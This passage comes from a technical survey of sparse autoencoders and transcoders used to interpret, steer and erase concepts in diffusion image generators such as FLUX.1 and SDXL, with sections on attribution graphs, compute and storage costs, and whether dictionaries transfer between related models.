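When the researchers looked at the features, they found that ITDA features typically represented colours, textures or regions of the image, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. The judge model's scores did not reflect this difference because a label such as "red areas" can be as accurate as "hats". The SAE features also covered more of the relevant area. The steering examples use only SAE features, so it is unclear how well ITDA features would work for editing. The researchers give no training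 time for FLUX.1, where running the generator to record the activations may take longer than building the dictionary.

### Predicting a layer's output from its input

Each transformer block contains a feed-forward network (MLP) that processes every position separately. An SAE on the MLP's output can find a "red" feature but can't show which features in the MLP's input produced it. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the link between two SAE features can vary with the input, so researchers would have to estimate it again each time.

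A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. The encoder measures each feature in the input, and the decoder adds that feature's direction to the output. Each feature therefore connects the MLP's input to its output, and researchers can follow the feature's effect on later features.

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders for FLUX.1 Schnell, each with 49,152 features. Adding the timestep as an input helped the text-stream transcoders but made almost no difference in the image stream. At block 6, the image transcoder had an error of 0.283 with 138 active features when it received the timestep, and an error of 0.306 with 126 active features when it did not.

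They also trained SAEs with the same architecture on three blocks. The transcoders did as well as the SAEs or slightly better at the same number of active features, so being able to trace links did not reduce accuracy. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs at once, the images kept their composition and style but lost some of the original textures and small objects.

### Tracing a feature back to its causes

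To find out what activates a feature, Mazur and colleagues choose a prompt, a denoising step and one target feature at one position. They run the generator once and then freeze the attention pattern and the scaling inside the normalisation layers at the values for this input. With these fixed, each earlier feature has a linear effect on the target's score $h^*$ (its value before the ReLU), and the score splits into a sum:

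$$h^* = b + \sum_j z_j \,(g_j \odot \text{gate}_j) \cdot f_j + \text{errors} + \text{inputs}$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of an earlier feature, $f_j$ is its direction, and $\text{gate}_j$ is the multiplier that the block applies to its MLP's output. The gradient $g_j$ measures how much the target's score changes with the residual stream just after that block. The errors are what the transcoders failed to predict, the inputs are the text and noise vectors that enter the first block, and $b$ contains the constants.

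In a made-up example, the target is a "red" feature and the prompt asks for a white stop sign. Features on the words "stop sign" contribute +6, features for "white" contribute −4, and the errors add 1. The total is 3, so the red feature is active and the sign comes out red. Removing the contribution from "stop sign" would bring the total to −3, which might correct the color.

Repeating the calculation for the most influential sources gives a graph of features leading to the target. Computing one graph takes about 40 minutes on an Nvidia H100. After pruning, a graph typically has about 300 nodes for an image feature and 500 for a text feature.

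The graphs are more complete for text features than for image features. Earlier features account for 84% of the score that the graph is meant to explain for text targets, but only 46% for image targets, where 30% falls into the error terms. To check the graphs, the researchers removed individual features from the unmodified FLUX.1 generator and measured the effect on others. The predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. This is direct evidence, which steering alone can't provide, that many of the links exist in the generator. But because the attention pattern is frozen, the graphs don't explain why one position attends to another.

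### Do the circuits lead to better edits?

Mazur and colleagues tested ten of their explanations by changing features during generation. Annotators judged the resulting images without knowing which edit had produced them.

In one test, they tried to overcome the generator's habit of giving objects their usual colour, as with red stop signs, even when the prompt asks for another. They reversed the red feature together with three companion features and compared ways of choosing the companions. The results cover eight prompts with 30 images each:

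| Features reversed | Requested colour appears | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red, plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red, plus three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red, plus three often active together with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Using the graph worked clearly better than reversing the red feature alone. An ordinary SAE could also find companion features, by choosing those often active together with red. The graph destroyed fewer objects than this method, but its lead for colour was not statistically significant. Nearly all the objects it destroyed came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, which failed in all 30 images. Red may be so important to recognising a strawberry that removing the colour also removes the strawberry.

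The graph's advantage was clearer on two other generators, where a vision-language model judged the images. When the object was originally red, the graph's companion features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of cases on FLUX.1 Dev, compared with 62.7% for features that were often active together. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%, but the graph's edit also destroyed a third of the objects.

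The graphs also showed that some features suppress others. One text feature is active on the word "dog" and lowers the scores of cat features. Reversing this feature alone turned no dogs into cats, and reversing the dog features alone did so in only 2.8% of images. Reversing both did so in 36.1%, even with weaker settings.

In another case, the graph for a feature that responds to reflections led the researchers to a similar feature one block earlier. Among images where the reflection faded, the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of 44 when they reversed the earlier feature and in 18 of 48 when they reversed the later one.

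Some results depend on who or what judges the images. For a baseball bat, annotators found that reversing features for related things, such as gloves and batters, left a plain wooden stick in 87.5% of images. The figure was 37.5% with the vision-language model, because it still labeled many of the sticks as bats.

The edits are also drastic. In the colour test, the researchers multiplied each feature's strength by −80, far outside its normal range, so the success rates don't show how much the features contribute in ordinary use. The researchers also searched about 2,000 features and 150 graphs for their examples and kept the graphs that suggested something to test, so a typical graph may be less informative.

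The graphs also show in more detail how the text stream's influence changes during denoising. In four-step generation, the text stream supplied 89.9% of the influence on image features at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Reversing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but reversing them during the last two never removed it. FLUX.1 Dev showed almost the same shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still supplied about a third of the influence near the end, so edits to the text features might still work later in denoising.

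### Tying features to named concepts

To gather each concept in a single feature, *SAEmnesia* starts from a normally trained TopK SAE and gives each labelled concept the feature that already responds to it most selectively. Training then continues with an added loss for every concept $c$ in the prompt:

$$-\log \sigma(v_c)$$

Here $v_c$ is the assigned feature's score before TopK, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 for a score of 0 and 0.05 for a score of 3, so training raises the feature's score whenever its concept is present. A sparsity penalty discourages other features from representing the same concept, and another penalty keeps features for different groups, such as objects and styles, from being active together. The labels come from the prompts, so nobody has to annotate images.

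Removing a concept then requires blocking only its assigned feature. On the objects in the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, *SAEmnesia* reports a 9.22% improvement over SAeUron, and a 28.4% improvement in removal accuracy when removing nine objects one after another. It also reduces the search for good settings by 96.67%. These are practical gains for anyone with a fixed list of concepts to block. But the added loss applies only when a concept is present, so it doesn't directly stop the "cat" feature from also responding to foxes. And because the SAE is trained to match each concept to one feature, the match isn't evidence that the generator itself stores each concept along one direction.

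*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) went further and fixed the whole list of concepts in advance. Its version has no encoder. It learns ten numbers for each concept, such as "blond hair" or "holding a gun", and a decoder that combines the numbers for all concepts in a prompt to reproduce the text encoder's output. Setting a concept's ten numbers to zero removes the concept, and replacing them with another concept's numbers swaps in that concept. Training on about 1,500 prompts took 12 minutes on one graphics card.

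They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with concept combinations that were missing from the training prompts. Changing the hair colour worked in every image they inspected (more than 50), though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. They note that hair colour may be an easy case. The method can't discover a concept that nobody listed. It also has no encoder, so it can't break down an arbitrary prompt, and each edit starts from a known combination of concepts.

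### Using a dictionary to change the weights

In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the SAE only to guide fine-tuning, so that the concept stays removed without the SAE. They train the SAE without concept labels and then compare two sets of prompts that differ only in whether they mention the target concept. Each feature's score is its average strength multiplied by the share of denoising steps at which it is among the most active. They select the features that score high on prompts with the concept and low on prompts without it.

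They then fine-tune a copy of the generator to suppress the selected features while keeping the others close to their original strengths. The fine-tuned generator runs at normal speed, but the change is harder to undo than in SAeUron and *SAEmnesia*, where removing the SAE restores the original model.

Jiang and colleagues tested the removal of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector counted exposed body parts, and the researchers used ordinary captions to check whether general quality had suffered. RECE and STEREO in this table are erasure methods that don't use a sparse dictionary:

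| Method | Body parts detected | FID on ordinary captions | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 582 | – | 26.63 |
| RECE | 54 | 42.19 | 26.14 |
| STEREO | 6 | 54.24 | 25.16 |
| PEAK | 6 | 41.59 | 26.46 |

STEREO removed as much nudity as PEAK but did more damage to ordinary images. RECE did little damage but left more nudity. PEAK did well on both measures and lowered the average success rate of adversarial prompts from 96.52% to 5.63%. The dictionary probably helps by identifying what to preserve as well as what to remove, but the methods also differ in how they change the weights, so the table doesn't isolate the dictionary's contribution. The detector also counts feet, bellies and armpits, and two of PEAK's six remaining detections were feet.

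### Working on the text encoder

In *Concept Steerers* (2025), Kim and Ghadiyaram trained SAEs on the output of the text encoder and used the features to change the prompt's meaning before it reaches the image network. The method works with generators as different as SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 Dev because it doesn't change the image network. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also works in the text representation, using an SAE to find and switch off the features of an unwanted concept.

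Researchers disagree about how secure this is. According to Shabalin and colleagues, *Concept Steerers* matched or exceeded methods without steering, even under adversarial attack. Jiang and colleagues object that the image network can still draw the concept after the text is changed, so an adversarial prompt can bring it back. Both claims can be true, since a method may outperform its competitors and still be vulnerable to some prompts.

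Text features have clearer limits for interpretation, because they show how the encoder represents the prompt, and the image network may not act on that representation. In FLUX.1's text stream, Mazur and colleagues found a feature for emptiness that is active on the word "without" in "a room without a cat". Yet the cat was absent from only 8.75% of images for such prompts, and strengthening the emptiness features raised this to just 12.5%. Reversing the text features for "cat" removed it every time. Someone who looked only at the text features would conclude that the generator had processed the prompt correctly, and would be unable to explain why the cat still appeared.

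### When a sparse dictionary isn't needed

Many editing tasks involve one attribute that the user can name in advance. Concept Sliders, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in 2023, handle these with a small addition to the generator's weights. The addition is trained on pairs of prompts or images that differ in the attribute, such as a younger and an older face, and the user sets its strength when generating an image. Each attribute needs its own training run, but for a handful of attributes this is simpler than training a dictionary and searching it for suitable features.

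ConceptAttention (Helbling et al., 2025) uses a diffusion transformer's own attention layers to find where a named thing appears in an image. The user supplies a word such as "dragon", and the method makes a heat map by comparing the word's representation in those layers with that of each image position. It needs no training and doesn't change the image. An SAE can also produce a heat map for dragons, but only if its dictionary has a suitable feature and someone has found it.

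Both methods require the user to know what to look for. One feature suppresses cats when the prompt mentions a dog, and a user would be unlikely to think of training a slider for it or requesting a heat map of it. Finding such features and learning what they do requires a dictionary learned without a list of concepts, along with something like a transcoder to show their effects.

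## What does it cost to train a dictionary?

Training the dictionaries for one study of a small image generator took about 670 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), while running the generator took 11. For a large generator such as FLUX.1, running the generator probably takes more GPU-hours than training the dictionaries, because each image requires far more computing. The full process consists of running the generator, storing or streaming its activations, training the SAE, and labelling and testing the features. Few papers report how many hours these steps take, so many of the figures below are estimates from published settings.

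### An itemised bill

Yeung and colleagues give the most detailed account, for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated 52,500 images in 50 denoising steps each and recorded one block:

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Generating images and recording activations | about 11 A100 GPU-hours |
| Fitting the linear predictions between steps | under 1 A100 GPU-hour |
| Training all reported SAEs | about 672 A100 GPU-hours |
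| Activations at all 50 steps | about 409 GiB |
| Activations at the six steps they used | about 48 GiB |
| Prepared inputs for one SAE | about 92 GiB |

SAE training took about 60 times as long as generation, partly because there were many SAEs, each trained for 30 passes through the data. The later experiments took about 13 GPU-hours on newer H200 processors. The paper doesn't give a price, but at an assumed $2 per A100-hour, the items in the table come to about $1,400.

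*How Small Can We Go?* (2026), a language-model study of ways to compress stored activations, shows the same pattern. It reports 218 GPU-hours for 119 SAE training runs on one Apple M5 chip, or just under two hours per run. Recording the activations of Pythia-1.4B took 2.8 hours. The study doesn't give the recording time for its other model, GPT-2. When the network is small and researchers train many SAEs on the same activations, training the SAEs takes most of the compute time.

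### Estimates for the larger runs

Neither Surkov et al. nor Shabalin et al. report GPU-hours or prices, but we can estimate storage and computation from their settings. At two bytes per number, each activation vector of length $d$ takes $2d$ bytes to store. A common rule of thumb is that a network needs two operations per weight to process a vector and six to train on it. An SAE with $n$ features has about $2nd$ weights, so it needs about $12nd$ operations per training vector.

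In SDXL Turbo, 1.5 million images with 256 positions each gave 384 million vectors per block. The table applies the rule to this run and three others, for a single pass through the data:

| Run | Vectors | Storage | SAE weights | SAE operations | Generator operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues, SDXL Turbo, one block | 384 million | 1.0 TB | 13 million | $3 \times 10^{16}$ | – |
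| Surkov and colleagues, FLUX.1 Schnell | 410 million | 2.5 TB | 75 million | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $1 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Shabalin and colleagues, FLUX.1 Schnell | 30 million | 0.2 TB | 393 million | $7 \times 10^{16}$ | $2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Xu and colleagues, one of 150 SAEs | 410 million | 0.9 TB | 42 million | $1 \times 10^{17}$ | $5 \times 10^{17}$ |

The storage column shows how much space it would take to save every vector, whether or not the researchers did so. The rule doesn't work for SDXL Turbo itself, because its U-Net uses different weights for grids of different sizes.

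For the FLUX.1 run, Surkov and colleagues used a million prompts and kept 10% of the 4,096 image positions. The generator, which has 12 billion weights, still had to process all 4,096, plus about 512 text positions. That took about $10^{14}$ operations per image, and in total roughly 600 times as much computation as training the SAE. This estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about two, because it leaves out the computation for attention and ignores that a double-stream block uses only half its weights on any one position.

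If a processor manages 100 trillion operations a second, about a third of an A100's peak, the generator takes about 300 GPU-hours and the SAE takes half an hour. In practice, SAE training is much slower. At that speed, one of Yeung and colleagues' default SAEs should take about six minutes, and 672 hours would be enough for thousands of them. Their small batches of 256 vectors may explain part of the gap. But even if the FLUX.1 SAE took 50 times as long as estimated, the generator would still use most of the GPU time.

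The ratio depends on a few settings. If the generator has $P$ weights and the researchers keep a share $r$ of the positions it processes, then for one SAE and one pass:

$$\frac{\text{generator operations}}{\text{SAE operations}} \approx \frac{2P/r}{12nd} = \frac{P}{6rnd}$$

This gives a ratio of about 600 for the FLUX.1 run and about 5 for the generators with 0.6 billion weights that Xu and colleagues studied. Training five SAEs on the same activations would therefore take about as much compute as one of those smaller generators. Going through the data 30 times instead of once divides the ratio by 30.

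### Storing activations or computing them again

Researchers can save activations to disk and reuse them, or run the generator while the SAE trains and discard each batch after use. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained 256 SAEs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, used the second approach and needed only one A100 to train an SAE. Saving the activations would have required about 2 TB of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 MB per second. But without saved activations, each new training run on the same layer has to compute them again.

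For the 150 SAEs of Xu and colleagues, this choice could determine whether training the SAEs or running the generators takes more computation. Training all the SAEs takes about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Running each generator once on all 475,000 training prompts takes about $3 \times 10^{18}$, but repeating the necessary runs for every SAE would take at least $7 \times 10^{19}$. Saving one training set for each of the ten combinations of generator and layer would avoid the repetition but require about 9 TB of storage.

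Saving the activations is more worthwhile with FLUX.1, because reading 2.5 TB at 500 MB per second takes 1.4 hours, while computing them again takes about 300 GPU-hours. A single stream of activations can also train several SAEs at once, if they all fit in memory. The SAE for the FLUX.1 run needs only about 1.2 GB in the usual training set-up, which uses 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser. Shabalin and colleagues report that the generator and its main text encoder need 48 GB.

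### How the costs multiply

Suppose a team starts from Surkov and colleagues' FLUX.1 run and extends it. Each row below adds one change to those above it, with a separate SAE for each block:

| Change | Storage | SAE operations | Generator operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run: one block, one step, 12,288 features | 2.5 TB | $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Generate in four steps and record all four | 10 TB | $7.4 \times 10^{17}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
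| Record all 19 double-stream blocks | 191 TB | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Double the width of each dictionary | 191 TB | $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Halve the height and width of the images | 48 TB | $7.1 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |

More steps increase the storage needed and the computing for both generation and SAE training. More blocks increase storage and SAE training but not generation, since the image passes through all the blocks anyway. A wider dictionary affects only SAE training. Storage becomes the obstacle first. Before the change in resolution, the computing comes to about 1,300 GPU-hours, which a small cluster could manage, but few research groups have 191 TB of fast disk to spare.

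An SAE that joins all steps into one long vector scales worse. At a fixed expansion factor, the dictionary grows with the input, so compute rises with the square of the number of steps. Using all 50 steps instead of six would take about 70 times as much compute. Yeung and colleagues kept every tenth step after measuring how well a recorded activation, once rescaled, approximates the activations at the steps that follow. The relative error was 0.05 when they kept every fifth step, 0.14 for every tenth and 0.41 for every twenty-fifth.

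Raising $k$ can be a more efficient use of compute than widening the dictionary. In the down.2.1 block of SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues gained 11 percentage points of explained variance by making the dictionary eight times as wide, which takes about eight times as much compute to train. Raising $k$ from 10 to 20 in the wider dictionary added another five points with almost no extra compute, but doubled the number of features to interpret in each activation.

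### Ways to save

One-step generators save the most computation. An ordinary guided generator runs its network about 100 times per image, twice at each of 50 steps, while SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 Schnell can run it once. But a dictionary trained this way learns only from activations computed from pure noise, so it can't show how features change during denoising, and whether it works on other steps or models has to be tested separately. One-step generation can also stop at the block being studied if the finished image isn't needed, which for block 18 of FLUX.1 would skip about half of the model's weights.

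Huang and colleagues also avoid the generation loop, by adding noise to real images and running the network once on each. This lets them record any denoising step without running the earlier ones. The SAE therefore trains on noisy real images rather than the generator's own half-finished images, and the two may differ, especially where the generator makes mistakes. They report 40 hours of training on eight A100s, or 320 GPU-hours, but don't make clear whether this covers all 28 blocks. If each block took that long, the total would be about 9,000 GPU-hours.

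Keeping activations from only a sample of positions in each image reduces storage and SAE training time, but the images must still be generated in full. Without sampling, the FLUX.1 run would have produced 25 TB of activations instead of 2.5 TB. Sampling probably loses little information, because neighbouring positions tend to have similar activations. Huang and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed new images about as well or better when trained on a sixteenth of the positions. Random sampling could still miss features for small or rare objects, and average reconstruction scores would hardly reflect this.

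Shabalin and colleagues used an estimated 2% of the computing in Surkov and colleagues' FLUX.1 run by combining one-step generation with smaller images and much less training data. Most of the saving comes from using about 117,000 images instead of a million. Reducing the images from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side cuts the number of image positions by a factor of 16, but it cuts the generator's work by a factor of only about six because the 512 text positions remain and now outnumber the image positions two to one. Lower resolution also loses fine detail, since each position covers a larger part of the scene.

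To fit the generator into memory, the researchers stored its weights in 4 bits instead of 16 and divided them among Google TPU chips with 128 GB of memory in total. The compressed weights take up about three quarters less space, but the number of operations doesn't fall. Rounding the weights also slightly changes the activations, and the paper doesn't report how this affects the features. Moving activations to ordinary memory did not slow training, possibly because running the generator was the slower step.

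### One dictionary for four blocks and 50 steps

In *SharedSAE* (October 2026), Lei and Yao train a single SAE on SDXL 1.0, covering all 50 denoising steps and the four blocks for which Surkov and colleagues trained separate SAEs. The SAE has 10,240 features, 20 of which are active at a time.

Activations from different blocks differ in size and distribution, so the method first divides each update by the typical size for its block, giving $\tilde x$. A small adapter $A_b$ for block $b$ then adjusts the result before it enters the shared encoder $E$. Leaving out the constant offsets, the features for block $b$ at step $t$ are:

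$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(E\,A_b(\tilde x) + \phi(t) + \phi(b,t))\bigr)$$

The term $\phi(t)$ shifts the feature scores according to the step, and $\phi(b,t)$ adds a small correction for the block. Training penalises large corrections, and it also penalises differences between the blocks' average feature strengths. The second penalty makes features easier to compare across blocks, but it means some of the sharing comes from the training objective rather than the generator.

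The shared SAE has 28.1 million parameters, 73% fewer than the 104.9 million in four separate SAEs of the same width. Even at four bytes per parameter, this saves only about 0.3 GB, and the number of operations per training vector hardly changes because each vector still passes through an encoder and decoder of the same size. The paper gives no GPU-hours or storage figures for training, but 10,000 prompts with 50 steps, four blocks and 1,024 positions produce about two billion vectors, which would take up 5.2 TB if they were all saved. Generating these images also takes at least a third more work than generating the 1.5 million one-step images for SDXL Turbo, since each of the 500,000 passes covers four times as many positions.

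The shared SAE left 40.0% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 49.2% for the separate SAEs. But Lei and Yao measured the separate SAEs on one-step SDXL Turbo and the shared one on 50-step SDXL, so the two figures describe different activations. Surkov and colleagues' own results imply that their SAEs with 5,120 features and $k = 20$ left 27.5% unexplained in SDXL Turbo. A difference in how the two papers measure variance might explain the gap between 27.5% and 49.2%. Testing whether sharing reduces accuracy would require training four separate SAEs on the same 50-step data.

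The adapters seem to help. Without them, the dictionary's effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions it covers, fell from 433 to 187. The four separate SAEs averaged 171, but together they may cover more directions than any one of them does. Removing the timestep terms made less difference, lowering the overlap between the features chosen for a concept in different time windows from 0.735 to 0.720.

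When Lei and Yao repeated the selection with different starting noise, the overlap was lower, at 0.525 for the shared SAE and 0.737 for the separate ones. In a list of ten features, about seven stay the same with the shared SAE and about eight and a half with the separate ones. Lei and Yao therefore average over several noise seeds, so each search for a concept's features requires more images.

A shared dictionary makes it possible to follow one feature through the network. Feature 6223 is active on the bodies of cats, dogs and horses. For most concepts, activity shifts from block down.2.1 towards mid.0 or up.0.1 during denoising.

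Lei and Yao also used the dictionary to remove nudity. On 142 prompts that tend to produce it, a detector flagged 59 images before the edit and one after, in which it had detected a foot. With the best competing method, it flagged 16. The main results don't measure damage to ordinary images, so part of this success could come from stronger edits. Removing one concept sometimes introduced another, such as a person in place of a horse. Styles were harder to remove, and suppressing 50 features per block instead of ten weakened them further but did not eliminate them.

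### Labelling, testing and everyday use

Most papers don't report the resources used to label and test features. Surkov and colleagues sent GPT-4o between 23 and 33 images per feature for labelling (their two descriptions of the procedure differ). Labelling all 5,120 features of one block would therefore take roughly 120,000 to 170,000 images. They also generated 100 images per feature to test whether features respond to matching prompts, so testing a sample of just 1,280 features takes 128,000 images. This is practical with a one-step generator, but a guided 50-step generator would need 12.8 million passes.

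Xu and colleagues avoid written labels by embedding up to 64 image patches per feature, or up to 1.2 million patches per dictionary. Their steering benchmark covers 1,000 cases, ten strengths, two retrieval methods and 45 combinations of dictionary and generator. That comes to about 900,000 images, nearly as many as both generators would produce if run once on every training prompt. Each tuning trial for an L1 or JumpReLU SAE lasts a fifth as long as a full run, so five trials double the total training time for that SAE.

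Using a finished dictionary takes little memory or storage. Cywiński and Deja report 2.8 GB of memory and 0.2 GB of storage for SAeUron, compared with 30.8 GB and 4.0 GB for the fine-tuning method SalUn. Most of the other methods also have to train a new model for each concept, while one SAE can handle many. These figures don't include the activations needed for training, which Cywiński and Deja describe as a problem for large datasets.

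### Compared with language models and with training a generator

SAEs for language models cost about the same as those for small image generators, but the reported figures vary widely:

- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives about 24 hours on one A100 for a language-model SAE, and 12 hours on two older RTX 3090s for one on a vision model.
- *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both used the same text and expansion factor, so the threefold difference must come from something else, such as how efficiently the training ran.
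- *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) used about 480 H100-hours for a set of SAEs trained on a billion tokens each, including preliminary experiments.

Running a large image generator to train SAEs can take much more computation than running a language model of similar size. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained 36 SAEs on LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion, using 150 million tokens. Running the model once over that many tokens takes about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, a small fraction of the $10^{20}$ for Surkov and colleagues' FLUX.1 run. The two models use about the same amount of computation per position, and most of the difference arises because Surkov and colleagues discarded 90% of the image positions after computing them.

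Training a dictionary takes much less compute than training the generator. By the same counting rule, training on an image takes three times as many operations as running the network on it once. Collecting activations from a million one-step FLUX.1 images therefore takes about as many operations as training FLUX.1 on 330,000 images of the same size. Training a generator on a billion images would take about 3,000 times as many operations as collecting those activations.

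## Do features carry over from one model to another?

Dictionaries trained on fast, distilled generators still work reasonably well on slower, related models. We know of no direct test of transfer between two image generators that share no training, so the evidence that features transfer across generators in general is indirect.

"Transfer" can mean three things. Method transfer means that the same training procedure, run from scratch on a new model, produces a useful dictionary. Dictionary transfer means that a trained dictionary works on another model without retraining. Concept transfer means that two separately trained dictionaries both have a feature for the same concept, such as tiger fur, even if the two features' directions are unrelated.

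It is well established that the method works on different kinds of models. Researchers have trained usable SAEs on U-Nets and diffusion transformers, and Olson and colleagues also used them on image encoders and on multimodal models, which process both images and text. Residualized SAEs, for example, worked on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DiT-XL/2, although transformers usually need their activations centred or whitened first. But this doesn't show that the models have features in common, since SAEs find readable features even in language models with random weights.

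For dictionaries and concepts, the evidence gets thinner as the models get further apart.

### The same model with more steps

The smallest change is to run the same model for more steps. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on SDXL Turbo generating images in one step, then applied them unchanged to the same model running in four steps. From the second step onwards, the model works on a partly denoised image, a kind of input that the SAEs' training data did not include.

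On 100 generated images, the SAEs with $k = 160$ still explained a high share of the variance at all four steps. The researchers also used cosine similarity to compare each position's feature strengths at neighbouring steps. The active features settled quickly and then stayed similar between steps.

The list of strengths can drift slowly even when neighbouring steps are very similar. If it turned by 4 degrees at every step, always in the same direction, the similarity between neighbouring steps would be 0.998, but between the first and last of 20 steps it would be only 0.24. This drift hardly matters over four steps but might over longer runs, which is a reason to train on all the steps. *SharedSAE* does this with one dictionary for several blocks and the whole denoising process.

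### From a fast model to its slower relative

Surkov and colleagues also applied the SDXL Turbo dictionaries to SDXL. They again used 100 images, but with 20 denoising steps and a grid of 1,024 positions instead of 256. The explained variance remained high throughout.

The features also changed SDXL's images. In one experiment, the researchers added a feature during only some of the 25 steps. Starting later kept more of the original picture, and features from up.0.1, the "style" block, began to take effect later than those from down.2.1, the "composition" block. Tinaz and colleagues found the same order in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where layout edits work early and style edits work best in the middle. So the transferred features seem to partly keep their block's role in the new model, which is better evidence of transfer than reconstruction alone.

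Without a comparison to an SAE trained on SDXL, we can't tell how much the borrowed dictionary loses. With 160 active features for a vector of 1,280 numbers, a dictionary can also reconstruct much of an activation from features that fit it poorly. A direct check would be to collect the images that activate a feature most strongly in each model and see whether they show the same thing.

For FLUX.1, the same researchers had to train a new SAE. They chose layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell because its activations had larger norms than those of other layers, and because experiments with removing layers, copying activations between images and simple steering all suggested that it has a large effect. The SAE uses 20 features at a time. It was trained on one-step generation, but its features also changed images that Schnell generated in four steps and images that FLUX.1 Dev, a slower related model, generated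 in 25 steps. The evidence is a set of examples, which show that the features can work in FLUX.1 Dev but not how often they do.

### The SANA test

The only benchmark figures for a borrowed dictionary come from Xu and colleagues. They ran the D-Scope steering benchmark on SANA with the 15 middle-layer dictionaries from its one-step student, SANA-Sprint. As before, gains are in SigLIP 2 similarity and changes elsewhere in LPIPS:

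| Measure | SANA-Sprint | SANA |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, single feature | 0.0306 | 0.0284 |
| Gain, dense direction | 0.0388 | 0.0348 |
| Gain, new prompt | 0.0379 | 0.0393 |
| Change elsewhere, single feature | 0.160 | 0.239 |
| Change elsewhere, dense direction | 0.147 | 0.219 |
| Change elsewhere, new prompt | 0.393 | 0.421 |

The single-feature rows are averages over the 15 dictionaries, with contrastive retrieval. Single features reached 79% of the dense direction's gain in SANA-Sprint and 82% in its teacher, SANA. The share rose only because the dense direction's gain fell by 10%, while the single features' gain fell by 7%. The higher share is therefore not evidence that the dictionaries work better in the teacher. Measured against the new prompt, the single features' share dropped from 81% in SANA-Sprint to 72% in SANA.

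Edits in SANA also disturbed more of the surrounding picture. But the disturbance also grew by about half for the dense direction, which the researchers computed from SANA's own activations. The extra disturbance therefore probably comes from the slower model and not from a poorly fitting dictionary. D-Scope adds the direction at every denoising step, so an edit has more chances to spread when there are more steps.

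Differences between the dictionaries also carried over. The L1 dictionary centred on the mean had the highest gain in both models, and the same three JumpReLU dictionaries came last, in the same order. This agreement would be unlikely if the borrowed directions had worked in SANA only by accident.

Steering uses only the decoder's directions, so the SANA results show that these directions still have the expected effect in the teacher, but not that the encoder still detects the concepts there. Explained variance depends on both the encoder and the decoder, but it doesn't measure what any feature means. Surkov and colleagues reported both explained variance and steering for SDXL, but their evidence for steering it consists of examples. Neither the SDXL nor the SANA experiment included an SAE trained on the slower model for comparison.

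### Why relatives are the easy cases

A distilled student usually starts with a copy of its teacher's weights. Training then changes those weights but doesn't need to reorganize them completely. The two models also have the same number of blocks, in the same order, with activations of the same length. A direction that represented tiger fur in the teacher can therefore represent something very similar in the student.

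None of this holds for models with separate training, even if their architecture is identical. Suppose a transformer represents tigers along the direction $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$. A tiger of strength 4 has the activation $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, and the matching feature scores 4. Now suppose that in a copy of this transformer, the second and third dimensions have traded places, both in the activations and in all the weights that use them. The copy generates exactly the same images, but its tiger activation is $(2, -2, 2, -2)$, on which the old feature scores

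$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-2) - 0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times (-2) = 0.$$

A dictionary trained on one of the two transformers fails on the other, even though both have the same concept. Nothing makes training runs that start from different random weights produce the same order of dimensions, or the same directions in general. SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt both have activations of length 1,152, so a dictionary from one could be applied to the other, but there is no reason to expect its features to mean anything there.

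Transferring features from a U-Net to a transformer adds further problems. An encoder for SDXL Turbo takes 1,280 numbers as input, but FLUX.1's activations have 3,072, so it can't run on them. The blocks don't correspond either. SDXL Turbo has one block that mainly affects composition and another that mainly affects style, and it isn't clear which of FLUX.1's 57 blocks to compare with each. The two architectures may also distribute the same information differently across positions, because only the U-Net changes the resolution of its grid from block to block.

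A linear map could in principle fix the mismatch in length and coordinates. In the example above, the map would swap the two dimensions back. Whether such a map exists between real generators is the most important open question for reusing dictionaries across architectures.

### Comparing architectures as a whole

Researchers can compare the dictionaries of different generators as a whole without matching individual features. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram trained separate TopK SAEs ($k = 32$) on two U-Nets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and on a diffusion transformer. They gave the models photographs with a little noise added and an empty prompt, averaged the activations over all positions, and trained the SAEs on the results.

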